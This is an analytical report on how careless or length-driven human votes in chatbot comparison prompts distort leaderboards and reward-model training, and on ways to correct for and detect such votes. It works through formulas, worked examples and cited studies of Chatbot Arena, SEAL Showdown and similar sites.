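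The length of the answers doesn't show whether streaming mainly helps people read or gives them visible work to admire. Either effect could be stronger for longer answers, which take more reading and also show more work. The penalty was 19 points when answers averaged under 300 characters and 48 points when they averaged over 1,500, but the estimates for short answers are very imprecise. When the researchers tested for a steady increase with length, they found no clear one.

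The researchers propose an experiment to test whether a readable pace helps an answer because people credit the model with effort or because the answer is easier to read. Everyone would wait equally long for the same answer, but some would see it appear at a readable pace and others would see most of it in a final burst. Half the readers would learn that software sets the pace regardless of how hard the model worked. If knowing this weakened the advantage of the readable pace, people had been crediting effort. Easier reading would be the better explanation if the advantage remained.

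Part of the penalty remained when both answers appeared all at once. Each still received fewer thumbs-up than answers in conversations where both streamed, a difference of 1.4 points from a base of 5.6%. The difference was 3.0 points for a stored answer next to a new one.

A commercial comparison prompt that streams both answers at a similar pace should largely avoid this problem. The size of the effect may also be specific to compar:IA. The experiment covered only repeated questions, and the ten most common accounted for 62% of the answers. Visitors were often asking a question someone had assigned them, so they may have cared less about the answers than the woman cares about her deposit.

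### Good reasons to prefer a longer answer

Users who choose longer, well-formatted answers may be choosing well. If a woman asks whether she can get her deposit back, the longer of two explanations of tenancy law is more likely to mention the exception that decides her case. She may read every word and prefer it for that reason.

The eye-tracking study by Lopez-Cardona and colleagues gives this view some support. The preferred answers were also longer, although answers averaged only 58 words and skimming saves little time when a person can read two of them in about half a minute. But the preferences apparently came from the dataset that supplied the answers, not from the study's participants, so nobody knows how carefully the original judges read.

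Formatting can make a long answer easier to understand. Nielsen (1997), in *How Users Read on the Web*, reported that 79% of his test users always scanned a new page and only 16% read word by word, and he advised websites to write scannable text. According to Wylie Communications' *They're not reading; write for skimmers instead*, he found such text 47% more usable than dense pages. That figure is second-hand and comes from a study of early websites, and a page can be more usable without being better understood. Still, a heading that read "Exceptions" would help the woman compare the two explanations more carefully, because she could go straight to the paragraph where they differ.

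A user may have a good reason to pick the longer answer without reading it. Suppose longer explanations are better in 65% of pairs. Someone who always clicks the longer one gets the better explanation 65% of the time and spends only a second choosing, which is reasonable if reading both takes five minutes. The company gains much less from that click, because it could have found the longer explanation itself by counting words.

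### Separating skimming from a real preference

An experiment could separate these possibilities by lengthening answers in two ways. Researchers would write a 200-word answer to each question and then two 400-word versions of it. One would add useful information, such as the exception to the deposit rule. The other would add only repetition of what was already in the short answer. All three would have the same formatting and stream at the same pace.

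Users would then compare the short answer with one of the long ones. Half of them, chosen at random, would see an ordinary comparison prompt. The others would first have to answer a simple question about a detail near the end of each answer, which they could do only if they had read that far. The results should depend on what users are doing:

| What users do | Useful addition against short answer | Padding against short answer, ordinary prompt | Padding against short answer, after reading both |
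|---|---|---|---|
| Judge the content | Long answer wins | Short answer wins | Short answer wins |
| Go by length without reading | Long answer wins | Long answer wins | Short answer wins |
| Like long answers for their own sake | Long answer wins | Long answer wins | Long answer wins |

The useful addition wins in every row, so ordinary voting data can't settle the question. The padded answers distinguish the users. If padding wins under the ordinary prompt but loses once people have read both answers, they had been judging by length instead of reading. If it still wins, people like long answers even when the extra words add no information, and a company might reasonably count that as a preference.

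Researchers would need about 1,600 votes on padded pairs from each group to have a good chance of detecting a five-percentage-point difference in how often padded answers win. They would also have to count the people who gave up when they saw the questions, because those who stayed might already be more patient readers. Being asked about details could make people value detailed answers more, so a small fall in the padded answers' win rate might understate how much skimming there was.

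## What low-effort choices do to rankings and reward models

Careless clicks count as much as careful ones. They may do very little damage, or they may reverse a result, depending mostly on whether they tend to favor the same model.

### Random votes

Suppose careful readers choose model A's answer over model B's with probability p, and a share λ of all votes is random. Random voters choose A half the time, so A's observed win rate is

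(1 − λ)p + λ/2

If 30% of votes are random (λ = 0.3) and A wins 55% of the rest (p = 0.55), A wins 0.7 × 0.55 + 0.3 × 0.5 = 53.5% of all comparisons. Its margin above 50% shrinks from 5 points to 3.5, which is 1 − λ times the original margin.

Users who always click the first answer have the same effect as users who click at random, as long as the product randomises the order. Model A's answer then comes first half the time, so these users choose it half the time. If the order is unbalanced, they favour the model that comes first more often. For example, if A came first in 60% of comparisons and 30% of users always clicked the first answer, A would win 53% of comparisons against an equally good model B.

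A smaller lead takes more votes to detect. Lee (2026), in *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?*, gives the standard approximation for the number of decisive votes:

n ≈ (z₁ + z₂)² / (4δ²)

Here δ is the distance between the win rate and 50%. The analyst chooses z₁ to limit the risk of a false alarm, which is seeing a difference that isn't there, and z₂ to limit the risk of missing a real one. With the usual 5% risk of a false alarm and an 80% chance of detecting a real difference, n is about 1.96/δ². Random votes multiply δ by 1 − λ, so they multiply the number of votes needed by 1/(1 − λ)².

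| Share of random votes | A's observed win rate | Votes needed to detect A's lead |
|---|---|---|
| None | 55% | 784 |
| 10% | 54.5% | 968 |
| 30% | 53.5% | 1,600 |
| 50% | 52.5% | 3,136 |
| 72% | 51.4% | 10,000 |

With 30% random votes, 1,120 of the 1,600 votes are careful and 480 are random. The company would need only 784 careful votes if there were no random ones, and it needs the other 336 to overcome the noise. If it could recognise and discard random votes, it could stop after collecting 1,120 in total, of which 784 would be careful.

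In the last row, 72% is the share of Copilot Arena votes that would have to be reflexive to explain why programmers chose the top completion 86% of the time. If that many votes were reflexive, the best model's 55% win rate against the worst would correspond to about 68% among programmers who compared the two completions. The stopping rule fits the data better, so the 68% only illustrates how much position could shrink the measured difference between models.

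### What happens to Bradley-Terry strengths

If one model's Bradley-Terry score is 1.0 higher than another's, careful readers choose it 73.1% of the time. If 30% of votes are random, it wins 66.2% of the time, which corresponds to a gap of about 0.67. On an Elo scale, a lead of 174 points would look like 117.

Large gaps shrink by a greater proportion. A gap of 3.0 falls to 1.49. No measured gap between two models can exceed 1.73, because even a model that careful readers always prefer would win only 85% of votes.

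This can put models that face different opponents in the wrong order. Suppose model X is 2.2 stronger than a weak model, Z, and the company compares it only with Z. Model Y is 2.0 stronger than Z, but the company compares it only with a model halfway between Y and Z. With 30% random votes, X seems to be 1.27 stronger than Z. Y seems to be 0.67 stronger than the middle model, which seems to be 0.67 stronger than Z. That puts Y 1.34 above Z and ahead of X, and collecting more votes wouldn't change the order.

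Real leaderboards compare each model with many others, which should make such reversals rarer, but they don't treat all models alike. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) audited Chatbot Arena using data on about 2 million comparisons. On some days the site picked models from OpenAI or Google at rates of up to 34%, ten times the highest rate for developers such as Allen AI. It had also quietly retired 205 of 243 public models, and Singh and colleagues show that retiring models can break the assumptions of the Bradley-Terry model. Some of these researchers work for Cohere, which competes on the site.

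### Votes that follow a cue

Now suppose a share λ of voters always picks the longer answer. If A's answer is longer in a share q of comparisons, its observed win rate is

(1 − λ)p + λq

Random voting is the special case where q is one half. For any other value of q, these votes favor one of the models.

Suppose 80% of voters read both answers carefully and prefer model A's 45% of the time, while the other 20% pick the longer answer, which is A's 80% of the time. A then wins 0.8 × 0.45 + 0.2 × 0.8 = 52% of votes and ranks above the model that careful readers prefer. With these preferences, A leads whenever more than about 14% of voters choose by length.

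More votes make the mistake look more certain. With 100 votes, the margin of error is about 10 points, so the company would probably call the models equal. With 4,900 votes, it would have an 80% chance of finding a statistically significant lead for the worse model.

Voters who always choose the longer answer also affect single pairs of answers. If 20% of voters always click the longer of two explanations of tenancy law, the shorter one gets half the votes only if 62.5% of careful readers prefer it. If 60% of careful readers prefer it, it gets 48% of the votes, and a reward model trained on such votes would learn to score the longer explanation higher.

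Users who read both answers and still prefer the longer one count as careful readers, so their votes are already part of p.

### When low effort is commoner on long answers

Random votes can also favor one model if people vote randomly more often on some kinds of answer than on others. In the example below, half of the comparisons are between short answers, such as pancake recipes, and half are between long ones, such as explanations of tenancy law. Model A is better at the long ones.

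| Comparisons | Careful readers choose A | Share of random votes | A's observed win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short answers | 42% | 10% | 42.8% |
| Long answers | 60% | 60% | 54.0% |
| All | 51% | 35% | 48.4% |

Careful readers slightly prefer A overall, but B wins the vote, even though no voter in this example chose an answer for its length. About 90% of votes are careful on recipes, where answers are short, but only 40% are on legal questions, where answers are long. A's advantage on legal questions therefore counts for less than half as much as the same advantage would on recipes.

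Satisficing theory predicts this kind of imbalance because long or difficult answers take more effort to compare. If a company knew the share of random votes, λ, for each kind of answer, it could divide each lead by 1 − λ and recover the true 51%. Without that information, it could choose the model that is better at answering questions about pancakes, even if its users care more about questions about their deposits.

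### Random votes in a real leaderboard

Zhao, Rush and Goyal (2024), in *Challenges in Trustworthy Human Evaluation of Chatbots*, tested how random votes affect the ranking on Chatbot Arena, a public comparison site. They took 55,000 votes that the site had released, covering 64 models, and treated the resulting ranking as correct. Then they replaced some of the votes with random ones and tracked three models in the new rankings.

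| Model | Original rank | 1% random | 5% random | 10% random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7b-chat | 21 | 21 | 20 | 21 |
| Llama-2-13b-chat | 39 | 39 | 41 | 34 |
| Mistral-7b-instruct-v0.2 | 36 | 38 | 38 | 41 |

One paper concludes that 10% of poor votes can move a model by five places. That is more than I would expect if the poor votes were random, since 10% random votes should shrink most leads by about a tenth and leave the order almost unchanged.

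Chance probably explains most of the movement in rank. Llama-2-13b-chat fell two places with 5% random votes and rose five with 10%, while Mistral fell. Sixty-four models form 2,016 pairs, so 55,000 votes average about 27 per pair. With so few votes per pair, changing some at random can easily reorder models of similar strength. Zhao and colleagues give a single rank for each model at each level of random voting, with no margin of error.

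They also replaced 10% of the votes with votes for a particular model, as a dishonest developer might. All three models they tested this way rose, and Mistral went from 36th to 29th. Voters who pick the longer answer would also push a model in a consistent direction, though less strongly, because no model always writes the longer answer.

The experiment doesn't show how many people on Chatbot Arena vote carelessly. Zhao and colleagues say they have no way of estimating it.

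### How small the real differences are

Whether 27 votes per pair is enough depends on how often the better model wins. Lee looked at 34 pairs of models on Chatbot Arena, each pair with at least 200 decisive votes. In the median pair, the better model won about 82% of the time, and 26 votes have a 90% chance of detecting a difference that large.

But in six of the 34 pairs, the better model won no more than 60% of the time. The median win rate among these six was about 57%, which would take 506 votes to detect. Comparisons this close were more common in data on code (41%) than in data on images (14%).

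Six pairs are a small sample. The estimate of 506 votes is also a best case, because Lee ignores ties and assumes that votes are independent. But the estimate already includes the effect of any random voting on Chatbot Arena. If a company compared the same models through an in-product prompt where a further 30% of votes were random, it would need about 1,030 votes.

The leading models on SEAL Showdown were closer than that. GPT-5 Chat's 19-point lead over Claude Opus 4.1 implies a win rate of about 52.7%. Detecting a difference that small with 80% power would take roughly 2,600 head-to-head votes. Copilot Arena's 11,604 votes average 258 for each pair of its ten models, enough to detect a win rate of about 59% or higher. The Bradley-Terry model also uses indirect comparisons, so it can work with fewer direct votes than these figures suggest.

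### Reward models trained on wrong labels

Since each pair of answers often has only one vote, a reward model has to learn from what many different pairs have in common.

Researchers usually simulate mistakes by swapping the "chosen" and "rejected" labels on some of the pairs. A random voter agrees with a careful reader half the time, so making a share λ of votes random has the same effect as swapping λ/2 of the labels. An experiment that swaps 20% of the labels therefore corresponds to 40% random votes, and one that swaps 50% corresponds to entirely random votes.

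Reward models can tolerate many low-effort votes. Shen, Sharma and Qin (2024), in *Towards Data-Centric RLHF*, found that swapping labels had little effect on performance until they had swapped a large share. Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, puts their threshold at 30–40%, which would correspond to 60–80% random votes. The reward models did become less confident as more labels were swapped, with their predicted probabilities drifting towards 50%, as expected from the formula for random votes.

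*Beyond Binary Preferences* (Afsharrad, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) used random labels instead of swaps. The researchers replaced some of the paid annotators' graded preferences in HelpSteer2 with random grades, then trained reward models on the data. The table shows how often these models scored the better answer higher on RewardBench, a standard test.

| Random labels | All categories | Ordinary chat | Harder chat |
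|---|---|---|---|
| None | 84.3% | 94.1% | 72.8% |
| 25% | 80.4% | 93.0% | 67.8% |
| 50% | 75.7% | 89.4% | 63.6% |
| 75% | 72.2% | 87.2% | 54.8% |
| 100% | 53.2% | 54.2% | 44.1% |

With 75% random labels, the reward model still did well on ordinary chat, but it was barely better than guessing on the harder comparisons. A developer who looked only at the average would miss this. On another test, RM-Bench, 25% random labels made no difference to the average.

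Wu also found that accuracy is a poor warning sign of swapped labels. He trained two reward models on about 160,800 pairs from HH-RLHF, a dataset of human choices published by Anthropic. Swapping 10% of the labels reduced accuracy by only 0.9 percentage points. But the average gap between the scores of the chosen and rejected answers halved at 16.3% swapped labels for the smaller model and 32.6% for the larger one. For small gaps, the formula predicts halving at 25%.

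A chatbot can turn out just as well when random votes shrink the differences between a reward model's scores. When developers train a chatbot on those scores, they usually penalize it for moving too far from the original chatbot. If random votes shrink every difference by a third, reducing the penalty by a third gives the same result. This doesn't work if the differences shrink unevenly. For example, if people vote randomly more often on long answers, the chatbot would learn less from comparisons of long answers than from comparisons of short ones, whatever the penalty.

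Random labels may also make a reward model rely more on length. In Wu's experiment, the correlation between an answer's length and its score rose from 0.16 with the original labels to 0.29 with 30% of them swapped. Random swaps don't favor longer answers, so this effect differs from learning from people who vote for the longer answer. Perhaps length is one of the easier patterns to learn when the labels contain little other information.

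### What the errors do to the chatbot

*Impact of Preference Noise on the Alignment Performance of Generative Language Models* (Gao, Alon and Metzler, 2024) measured the effect on the chatbot itself. The researchers trained small language models to summarise posts and hold conversations, using preference pairs directly instead of a separate reward model. A larger model provided the correct labels, and the researchers made some of them wrong, so they knew exactly how many errors there were. They counted how often the trained model's answers beat those of the model they started with.

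When fewer than 30% of labels were wrong, each additional 10 percentage points of errors lowered the win rate by less than 10 points. Above 40%, the same increase lowered it by 20 to 30 points. This is roughly as expected, because every 10 points of errors removes the same amount of useful signal, and at 40% another 10 points would remove all that is left.

Training still helped when 45% of the labels were wrong, which is the error rate expected if 90% of votes were random. Training on entirely random labels made the model slightly worse. This is the best evidence that careless votes don't necessarily ruin training, although all the errors were simulated and a model judged the results.

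Wu seems to disagree with Gao and colleagues about how much harm labeling errors on close pairs do. When Wu swapped the labels on the 30% of pairs with the smallest differences in score, the reward model learned almost nothing useful. Swapping the 30% with the largest differences did far less harm. Gao and colleagues tested errors that were more common on close pairs, but found them no worse than the same number of errors spread evenly.

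Gao and colleagues never made the wrong label more likely than the right one, however close the pair was, whereas Wu reversed the labels on all close pairs. Users who click randomly when two answers are hard to tell apart would produce errors like those in Gao and colleagues' experiment. Users who pick the longer answer could produce errors closer to Wu's, because they would consistently choose the wrong answer when the better one was slightly shorter.

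Wu also used reward models to pick the best of up to 64 answers to each of 200 prompts. When models were trained with half the labels swapped, their picks scored no better than random ones on the reward model trained on the original labels. But their own scores for those picks kept rising as the number of answers grew, so a developer watching only those scores would have seen steady improvement.

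### Training that allows for errors

If a developer knows roughly how many labels are wrong, they can build that into the training. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Unbiased Alignment for Large Language Models with Noisy Preferences*, do this by reversing the formula for random votes. Ordinary training minimises −log(1 / (1 + exp(−d))), where d is the chosen answer's score minus the rejected answer's. They replace it with

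−log((exp(d) + a) / (exp(d) + 1)), where a = η / (1 − η)

and η is the share of labels that the developer assumes to be swapped. With 30% random votes, η is 0.15 and a is about 0.18. The correction turns the shrunken gap of 0.67 back into 1.0.

Ordinary training adjusts a reward model most when a label strongly contradicts the model's current scores, as mistaken labels often do. With the new formula, labels that strongly contradict the scores cause almost no adjustment.

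Wang, Liu and colleagues tested this by using reward models to pick the best of 20 answers, then using GPT-5 to judge whether that pick beat the chatbot's default answer.

| Chatbot and task | Training | No extra swaps | 20% swapped | 40% swapped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B, summaries | Ordinary | 79.4% | 76.4% | 69.1% |
| Llama-3.2-3B, summaries | Corrected | 82.8% | 83.2% | 77.5% |
| Qwen-3-1.7B, dialogue | Ordinary | 63.4% | 55.5% | 43.9% |
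| Qwen-3-1.7B, dialogue | Corrected | 67.6% | 61.8% | 58.2% |

The correction helped most when many labels were wrong. In the worst case, ordinary training produced a reward model whose choices were worse than the default answers.

Mathematically, the developer can safely overestimate the share of wrong labels if the true share is below half and all careful readers would prefer the same answer in each pair. This is useful because nobody knows the true share. But careful readers often disagree. Suppose they split 60% to 40% on a pair and nobody votes carelessly. A developer who assumed that 30% of labels were swapped would adjust the split to 75% to 25%, making a mild preference look strong.

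The second assumption also limits how well the method can correct for people who vote by length. If 20% of voters chose the longer explanation of tenancy law for its length, the shorter one would still win the majority if all careful readers preferred it. If only 60% of careful readers preferred it, the longer one would get most of the votes, and the correction would strengthen the wrong preference.

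In *When Human Preferences Flip*, Xu, Ye and colleagues (2025) allow the chance of a labeling error to vary between pairs of answers. Their method estimates this chance from the length of the answers, how predictable the text is to the chatbot in training, and the gap between that chatbot's implied scores for the two answers. If an error seems more likely than not, training treats the label as reversed. The method's guarantee depends on accurate estimates of these chances.

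This method suits cases where people vote randomly more often on long answers. It works less well for people who vote for the longer answer, because it uses only the average length and the size of the difference in length, not which answer is longer. It could learn that people make more mistakes when one answer is much longer, but not that those mistakes favor the longer one.

Developers can also leave out suspicious pairs. *Two Minds Better Than One* (2025) reports that reward models learned faster and generalised better from pairs it classed as robust. Gao and colleagues found that filtering pairs by a model's confidence helped with some types of error. But filtering can also remove careful votes on close or unusual answers, which may be the votes a developer most needs.

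All these methods need an estimate of how many labels are wrong, and published estimates are high. *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (2026) puts the figure for HH-RLHF at 39%. If random voting caused all these errors, about 78% of the votes would have to be random, which seems very unlikely. Most of the 39% is presumably disagreement between people who read the answers, so it can't be used as an estimate of careless voting.

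### Whether large samples make noise harmless

A company with millions of users might reasonably decide not to worry about random votes. Even if 30% of votes were random, a million votes on one pair of models would give the company an 80% chance of detecting a true lead of 0.2 percentage points. If random voting is equally common on all kinds of answer and the order of the answers is properly randomised, the company can be fairly confident which model is better.

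The company would still underestimate how much better the stronger model is. This matters if that model is also slower or more expensive, because the company has to decide whether the improvement justifies the extra time or money. Collecting more votes would not correct the underestimate. It would only make the estimate of the shrunken lead more precise.

Samples can also be small even when the total number of votes is large. In the audit by Singh and colleagues, the 83 open-weight models together received an estimated 29.7% of Chatbot Arena's data, about 0.4% each on average, while OpenAI's models received 20.4%. A company that divides its votes among many models, languages and types of question may have too few in each group to average out the noise.

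Large samples also don't help if voters share the same error. Lee calculates that detecting a 55% win rate with 90% power takes 1,051 independent votes. If every pair of votes had a correlation of just 0.001, no number of votes would be enough. Lee found almost no correlation between Chatbot Arena votes on the same prompt, but this doesn't rule out a preference for longer answers that affects votes on every prompt.

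The closer two models are, the fewer voters who choose by length it takes to reverse their order. When careful readers preferred the model with longer answers 45% of the time, about 14% of voters had to choose by length to put it ahead. At 49%, just over 3% would be enough. With a million votes, a company can detect differences that small, but it can't tell from the win rate alone whether they come from careful readers or from people voting by length.

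## Detecting low-effort choices

To find low-effort choices, a company could record how long each user took, ask questions with a known answer, or look at what users did next. Each method misses some kinds of low-effort choice, and most also flag some careful ones.

### Response time

The simplest method is to flag votes that came too quickly. The company picks a reading speed that few people exceed and works out how long both answers would take to read at that speed. Suppose a user is comparing two explanations of 600 words each. At Carver's skimming speed of 450 words a minute, reading all 1,200 words takes 160 seconds. If the user votes after 20 seconds, they have had time for about 150 words, so they can't have read both.

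She may still have chosen well. If she lives in Scotland and one explanation opens by describing the law in England, 20 seconds is enough time to choose. The minimum for her two 80-word pancake recipes would be about 21 seconds, but she noticed the buttermilk almost at once. People can judge fastest when one answer is clearly worse, so a minimum time based on length tends to flag careful votes on the easiest pairs.

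A minimum time also flags people who read fast. For *Does Reasoning Improve Psychological Depth in Large Language Models?* (2026), annotators compared 60 pairs of AI-written stories of roughly 500 words each and rated every pair on six qualities. The fastest annotator took a median of 108 seconds per pair, which is over 550 words a minute even with no time spent on the ratings. The researchers kept this annotator's data because the annotator was a professional reader who worked at a steady pace, and removing the data changed win rates by only 0.2 to 1.9 points.

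The last two reasons are weak. Someone who skims every pair also works at a steady pace. If six of the seven annotators preferred one side 60% of the time and the seventh clicked at random, removing the seventh would change the result by only 1.4 points. An earlier version of *Does Reasoning Improve Psychological Depth in Large Language Models?* acknowledges that the checks don't rule out noisy annotation.

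Slow votes can be careless too. If a user's phone rings and she clicks an answer four minutes later without having read either, she still passes a 160-second minimum. *LLM-as-a-Judge & Reward Model* (2024) reports that people scoring AI answers took about two and a half minutes on average. When two people's scores differed widely, one of them had often either given several answers the same score very quickly or taken more than 1,000 seconds.

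The company also has to decide when to start timing each choice. If two answers take 30 seconds to stream, users can read them as they appear, so timing from the end of the stream makes careful readers look hasty.

A company can learn more from response times about groups of users than about individuals. At Brysbaert's average reading speed, 100 words take 25 seconds. If the typical response time rose by five seconds for every 100 words added to a pair of answers, users would be reading roughly a fifth of the added text. A company could also compare response times by position, as Chi and colleagues did for Copilot Arena, to see whether people stop after the first answer. It could use either method without deciding which individual votes are careless.

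Some companies act on response times immediately. In *Finding the Subjective Truth*, Christodoulou and Kuhlmann-Jørgensen (2024) describe how their company, Rapidata, collected over 2 million choices between AI-generated images through mobile apps. Anyone who answered faster than a set minimum had to wait five seconds before continuing. The delay makes rushing less rewarding, but it also makes response times less useful as evidence, because people who learn about the penalty can look away until enough time has passed and then click anything.

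### Questions with a known answer

Survey researchers often include an attention check, a question that anyone who reads it should get right. A common type is the instructed item, which includes the option to choose, as in "select 'strongly disagree' for this statement". With five options, someone who answers at random fails it 80% of the time.

A comparison prompt can check for low effort by showing a pair in which one answer is obviously bad. There are only two answers, so a user who clicks at random passes half the time. Five checks would reduce the chance of passing them all to about 3%. Most SEAL Showdown participants made three comparisons or fewer, so they would leave before a company had learned much about them.

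Check questions, which have known answers, also catch careful people who make a mistake. For *Beyond Labels* (2026), researchers paid people to select and rank words, and excluded anyone who got even one check question wrong. If careful people get 2% of check questions wrong, a rule like this excludes about 10% of them after five questions.

Rapidata mixes easy image comparisons in with the real ones and may disqualify people who get them wrong. Seeing a distorted picture of a giraffe does no harm to someone who is comparing pictures for a stranger. But if a product shows a tenant a false explanation of tenancy law and she chooses it, she could rely on it and lose her deposit. Even if she chooses the correct explanation, she has spent time on a comparison that gives the company no information about its models, and she has seen the product give a terrible answer.

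A company could plant something harmless instead, such as an answer to a different question. That would be safer, but a user could spot it and pass the check with one glance at each answer.

One check per user can still show how common random clicking is, though not who does it. If careful readers never fail and random clickers fail half the time, the share of random clickers is twice the failure rate. For example, if 15% of users fail, 30% click at random. To estimate that 30% to within five percentage points, the company would need to show planted answers to about 780 users, and about 120 of them would continue their conversations from a bad answer.

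This estimate leaves out everyone who stops at the first acceptable answer. If they read the good answer first, they accept it, and if they read the planted bad answer first, they reject it and move on to the good one. They pass the check every time without comparing two acceptable answers, which is what the company needs them to do.

### The same pair twice

Repeating the same comparison can separate people with a preference from people who pick at random, as it did in Converse's analysis. If the company also swaps the answers' positions in some of the repeats, as the PARIKSHA researchers did, it can work out how many people always click the same side.

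Suppose every user does one of three things. A share c always chooses the same answer, a share l always clicks the same side, and a share r clicks at random. If the company repeats a pair without moving the answers, the share of users who choose the same answer again is

U = c + l + r/2

If it swaps the answers, the people who always click the same side now choose the other answer, and the share becomes

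S = c + r/2

Let U be the share of users who choose the same answer again when nothing moves, and S the share who do so after the answers swap sides. The share who click by side, l, is U − S, and the share who click at random, r, is 2(1 − U). For example, if U is 85% and S is 65%, then 20% of users click by side, 30% click at random and 50% choose based on something in the answers.

People in that last group aren't necessarily reading the answers, because someone who always clicks the longer one also chooses consistently, wherever it appears. As in the earlier calculation, the 30% may include careful readers with no preference. Repeating a comparison is also hard in a live product. A user who has just chosen between two explanations of tenancy law would find it odd to see them again a minute later, and might remember which one they clicked.

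Researchers can also look for people who favor one side without showing any pair twice. *False Discovery Rate Control and Statistical Quality Assessment of Annotators* (2016) estimates each annotator's lean towards one position together with the quality of the items. Controlling the false discovery rate means limiting the share of flagged people who did nothing wrong, which matters a great deal when there are many users. Someone with no lean has about a 2% chance of clicking the same side at least nine times out of ten. Among 100,000 such users, a company that flagged everyone with that record would wrongly accuse about 2,100. After only three comparisons, a quarter of users with no lean will have clicked the same side every time.

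### Models of rater reliability

In 1979, the statisticians Philip Dawid and Allan Skene published the best-known method for judging raters when the right answers are unknown. They designed it to combine several doctors' assessments of the same patients. It starts by treating the majority view of each patient as correct and counting how often each doctor departs from it. It then recalculates the most likely answers, giving more weight to the doctors who seem reliable, and uses those answers to re-estimate each doctor's reliability. It repeats these steps until the estimates settle.

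The weights can overturn a majority. Suppose one rater is right 90% of the time and chooses answer A, while two others are right 60% of the time and choose B. The first rater's vote favors A by 9 to 1, and the other two votes each favor B by 1.5 to 1. The combined odds are 9 / (1.5 × 1.5), or 4 to 1, in favor of A.

The method needs several raters for each item and many items for each rater. Comparison prompts usually provide neither, because each user asks their own question and makes few comparisons.

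A company can partly address this by comparing a user's votes with the overall strengths of the models. *Crowdsourcing subjective annotations using pairwise comparisons reduces bias and error* (2023) suggests two ways to do this. One measures whether a person's choices tend to follow the differences in rating between the items. The other calculates how probable each choice was and flags people who keep making improbable ones. Both become more reliable when each person makes more comparisons, but for a fixed number of votes, that means collecting them from fewer people.

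When each person casts only a few votes, a company can't reliably identify users who click at random, even from the most suspicious records. Suppose 30% of users click at random and the rest are careful users who pick the stronger model's answer two-thirds of the time. In three comparisons, a random clicker will pick the weaker model every time with probability 12.5%, and a careful user with probability 3.7%. Because careful users are more common, a user with this record has only about a 59% chance of being a random clicker. If the company removes everyone with this record, about four in ten of the people removed will be careful users.

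By the formula in the previous section, telling such a careful user from a random clicker with reasonable confidence would take about 71 votes. Scale AI reports that users with fewer than 20 comparisons supplied 95.3% of SEAL Showdown's data, so hardly any of it comes from users the company could assess this way. Chatbot Arena has some heavier users. In a log of its votes from 2023 and 2024, the most active 1% of voters cast 22% of the votes on models whose versions stayed fixed, or roughly 55 to 70 votes each. The log identifies voters by network address, which several people can share, so some of these voters may be more than one person.

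Collecting more votes doesn't always help detect low-effort choices. If most users choose the longer answer, a method that learns from the majority will treat length as correct and rate the few people who read carefully as unreliable.

### What users do before and after choosing

A user's behavior around the vote might show whether it reflects a real preference. If a user copies a paragraph from the chosen explanation into a letter they are writing, they presumably think it's good. If they immediately ask the same question again, they may have chosen badly.

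SEAL Showdown continues the conversation from the winning answer and nudges users towards the winning model, so a follow-up question or a switch to that model is poor evidence of a careful choice. Copying from the chosen answer shows that it was useful, but not that the user preferred it to the other one, because someone who clicked at random may read the answer afterwards and find it good enough to copy.

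Nobody seems to have published a test of whether later behavior identifies careless votes on chatbot answers. A company could run one by comparing users who chose between two models' answers with users who were randomly shown one of those models' answers and not asked to compare. If careful choices matter, the first group should correct the chatbot or repeat their question less often. If both groups did so equally often, either the choices contained little information or the answers were usually equally useful. Seeing a second answer could also change what people ask next, so the comparison wouldn't be perfect.

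Behavior before the vote is easier to interpret. *BIGCODEARENA* (Zhuo, Jin and colleagues, 2025) describes a public site where two models write code for the same request and visitors can try the resulting programs side by side. The site collected over 14,000 conversations in five months. For their ranking, the researchers kept only the 4,731 votes from conversations with at least two turns in which code had run.

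The site seems to run the code automatically, so this filter mainly ensures that the voter had a result to look at. Clicks and keystrokes inside a program are better evidence that someone tested it. Zhuo and colleagues recorded these, and 72% of the 5,557 test sessions they analysed lasted 30 seconds or less. Thirty seconds may be enough to see that a button doesn't work, but probably not to test a whole game. For ordinary text, the closest equivalents are scrolling to the end of both answers or opening a collapsed one, but a user can do either without reading.

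### Asking other people to judge

A company can also ask someone else to repeat the comparison. Two experts who relabelled BigCodeArena votes reportedly agreed with the original voters 80.4% and 86.0% of the time, and with each other 83.2% of the time. The first two figures also average 83.2%, so the experts agreed with the original voters about as often as they agreed with each other.

This suggests that few of those votes were random. If there were only two possible answers and 10% of the original votes had been random, average agreement with the experts should have fallen to about 80%. But BigCodeArena is a favourable setting, because its voters could see the programs running and included 15 volunteers whom the researchers had recruited for their programming experience and given detailed guidelines. The result is weak evidence about users who click an answer just to get back to a spreadsheet.

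An expert disagreed with the original voters in 14% to 20% of cases, but this also doesn't show that those voters were careless, because the experts disagreed with each other almost 17% of the time. Careless people who follow the same cue will always agree, even on comparisons that divide careful readers.

| Two people who | Chance that they choose the same answer |
|---|---|
| Read both answers, when 90% of careful readers prefer one | 82% |
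| Read both answers, when 60% of careful readers prefer one | 52% |
| Click at random | 50% |
| Always click the longer answer | 100% |

On the close pair in the second row, a company could hardly tell careful readers from random clickers by how often they agree.

Some of the disagreement comes from real differences between groups. In *Unpacking Human Preference for LLMs*, Petrova, Gordon and Blindow (2026) paid 23,404 people in Britain and the United States to compare chatbots for the HUMAINE project. British participants aged 18 to 34 ranked Magistral Medium second out of 28 models, while those 55 and over ranked it tenth. If a company asked a 25-year-old to check a 60-year-old's votes, some careful votes would look like mistakes.

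For *WebCraftBench*, Liu, Zou and colleagues (2026) sampled 200 comparisons of web applications from an internal site at the technology company Tencent; 197 had usable applications. To eliminate what they call "irresponsible votes", they had six additional annotators review and fix every vote, and two others then check a random 20%. They used the corrected votes to test an automated judge, which agreed with 85.3% of them.

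They don't report how many votes the annotators changed in the review, so readers can't tell how common irresponsible votes were. They also don't explain how the annotators told an irresponsible vote from an unusual preference. In one vote that stood after the review, the person chose a polished application that crashed on its main function over a plainer one that worked. That choice could easily look careless, but the person may have cared more about appearance. With a private question like the woman's, a reviewer also wouldn't know what she needed the answer for.

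### Monitoring messages instead of votes

HUMAINE checked for low effort during the conversation. Participants sent each message to two chatbots at once and had to send at least three before they could vote. GPT-4o mini checked for one-word messages, repeated copying and pasting, and abrupt changes of subject. Participants it flagged got advice on how to do better, and those who received three warnings had to leave the study. This affected less than 1.6% of the sample.

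The number removed isn't an estimate of careless voting, because a participant can write three thoughtful messages and then click at random, and the monitor wouldn't detect it. The warnings probably made some people put more effort into their messages, which would lower the number removed without necessarily improving their votes.

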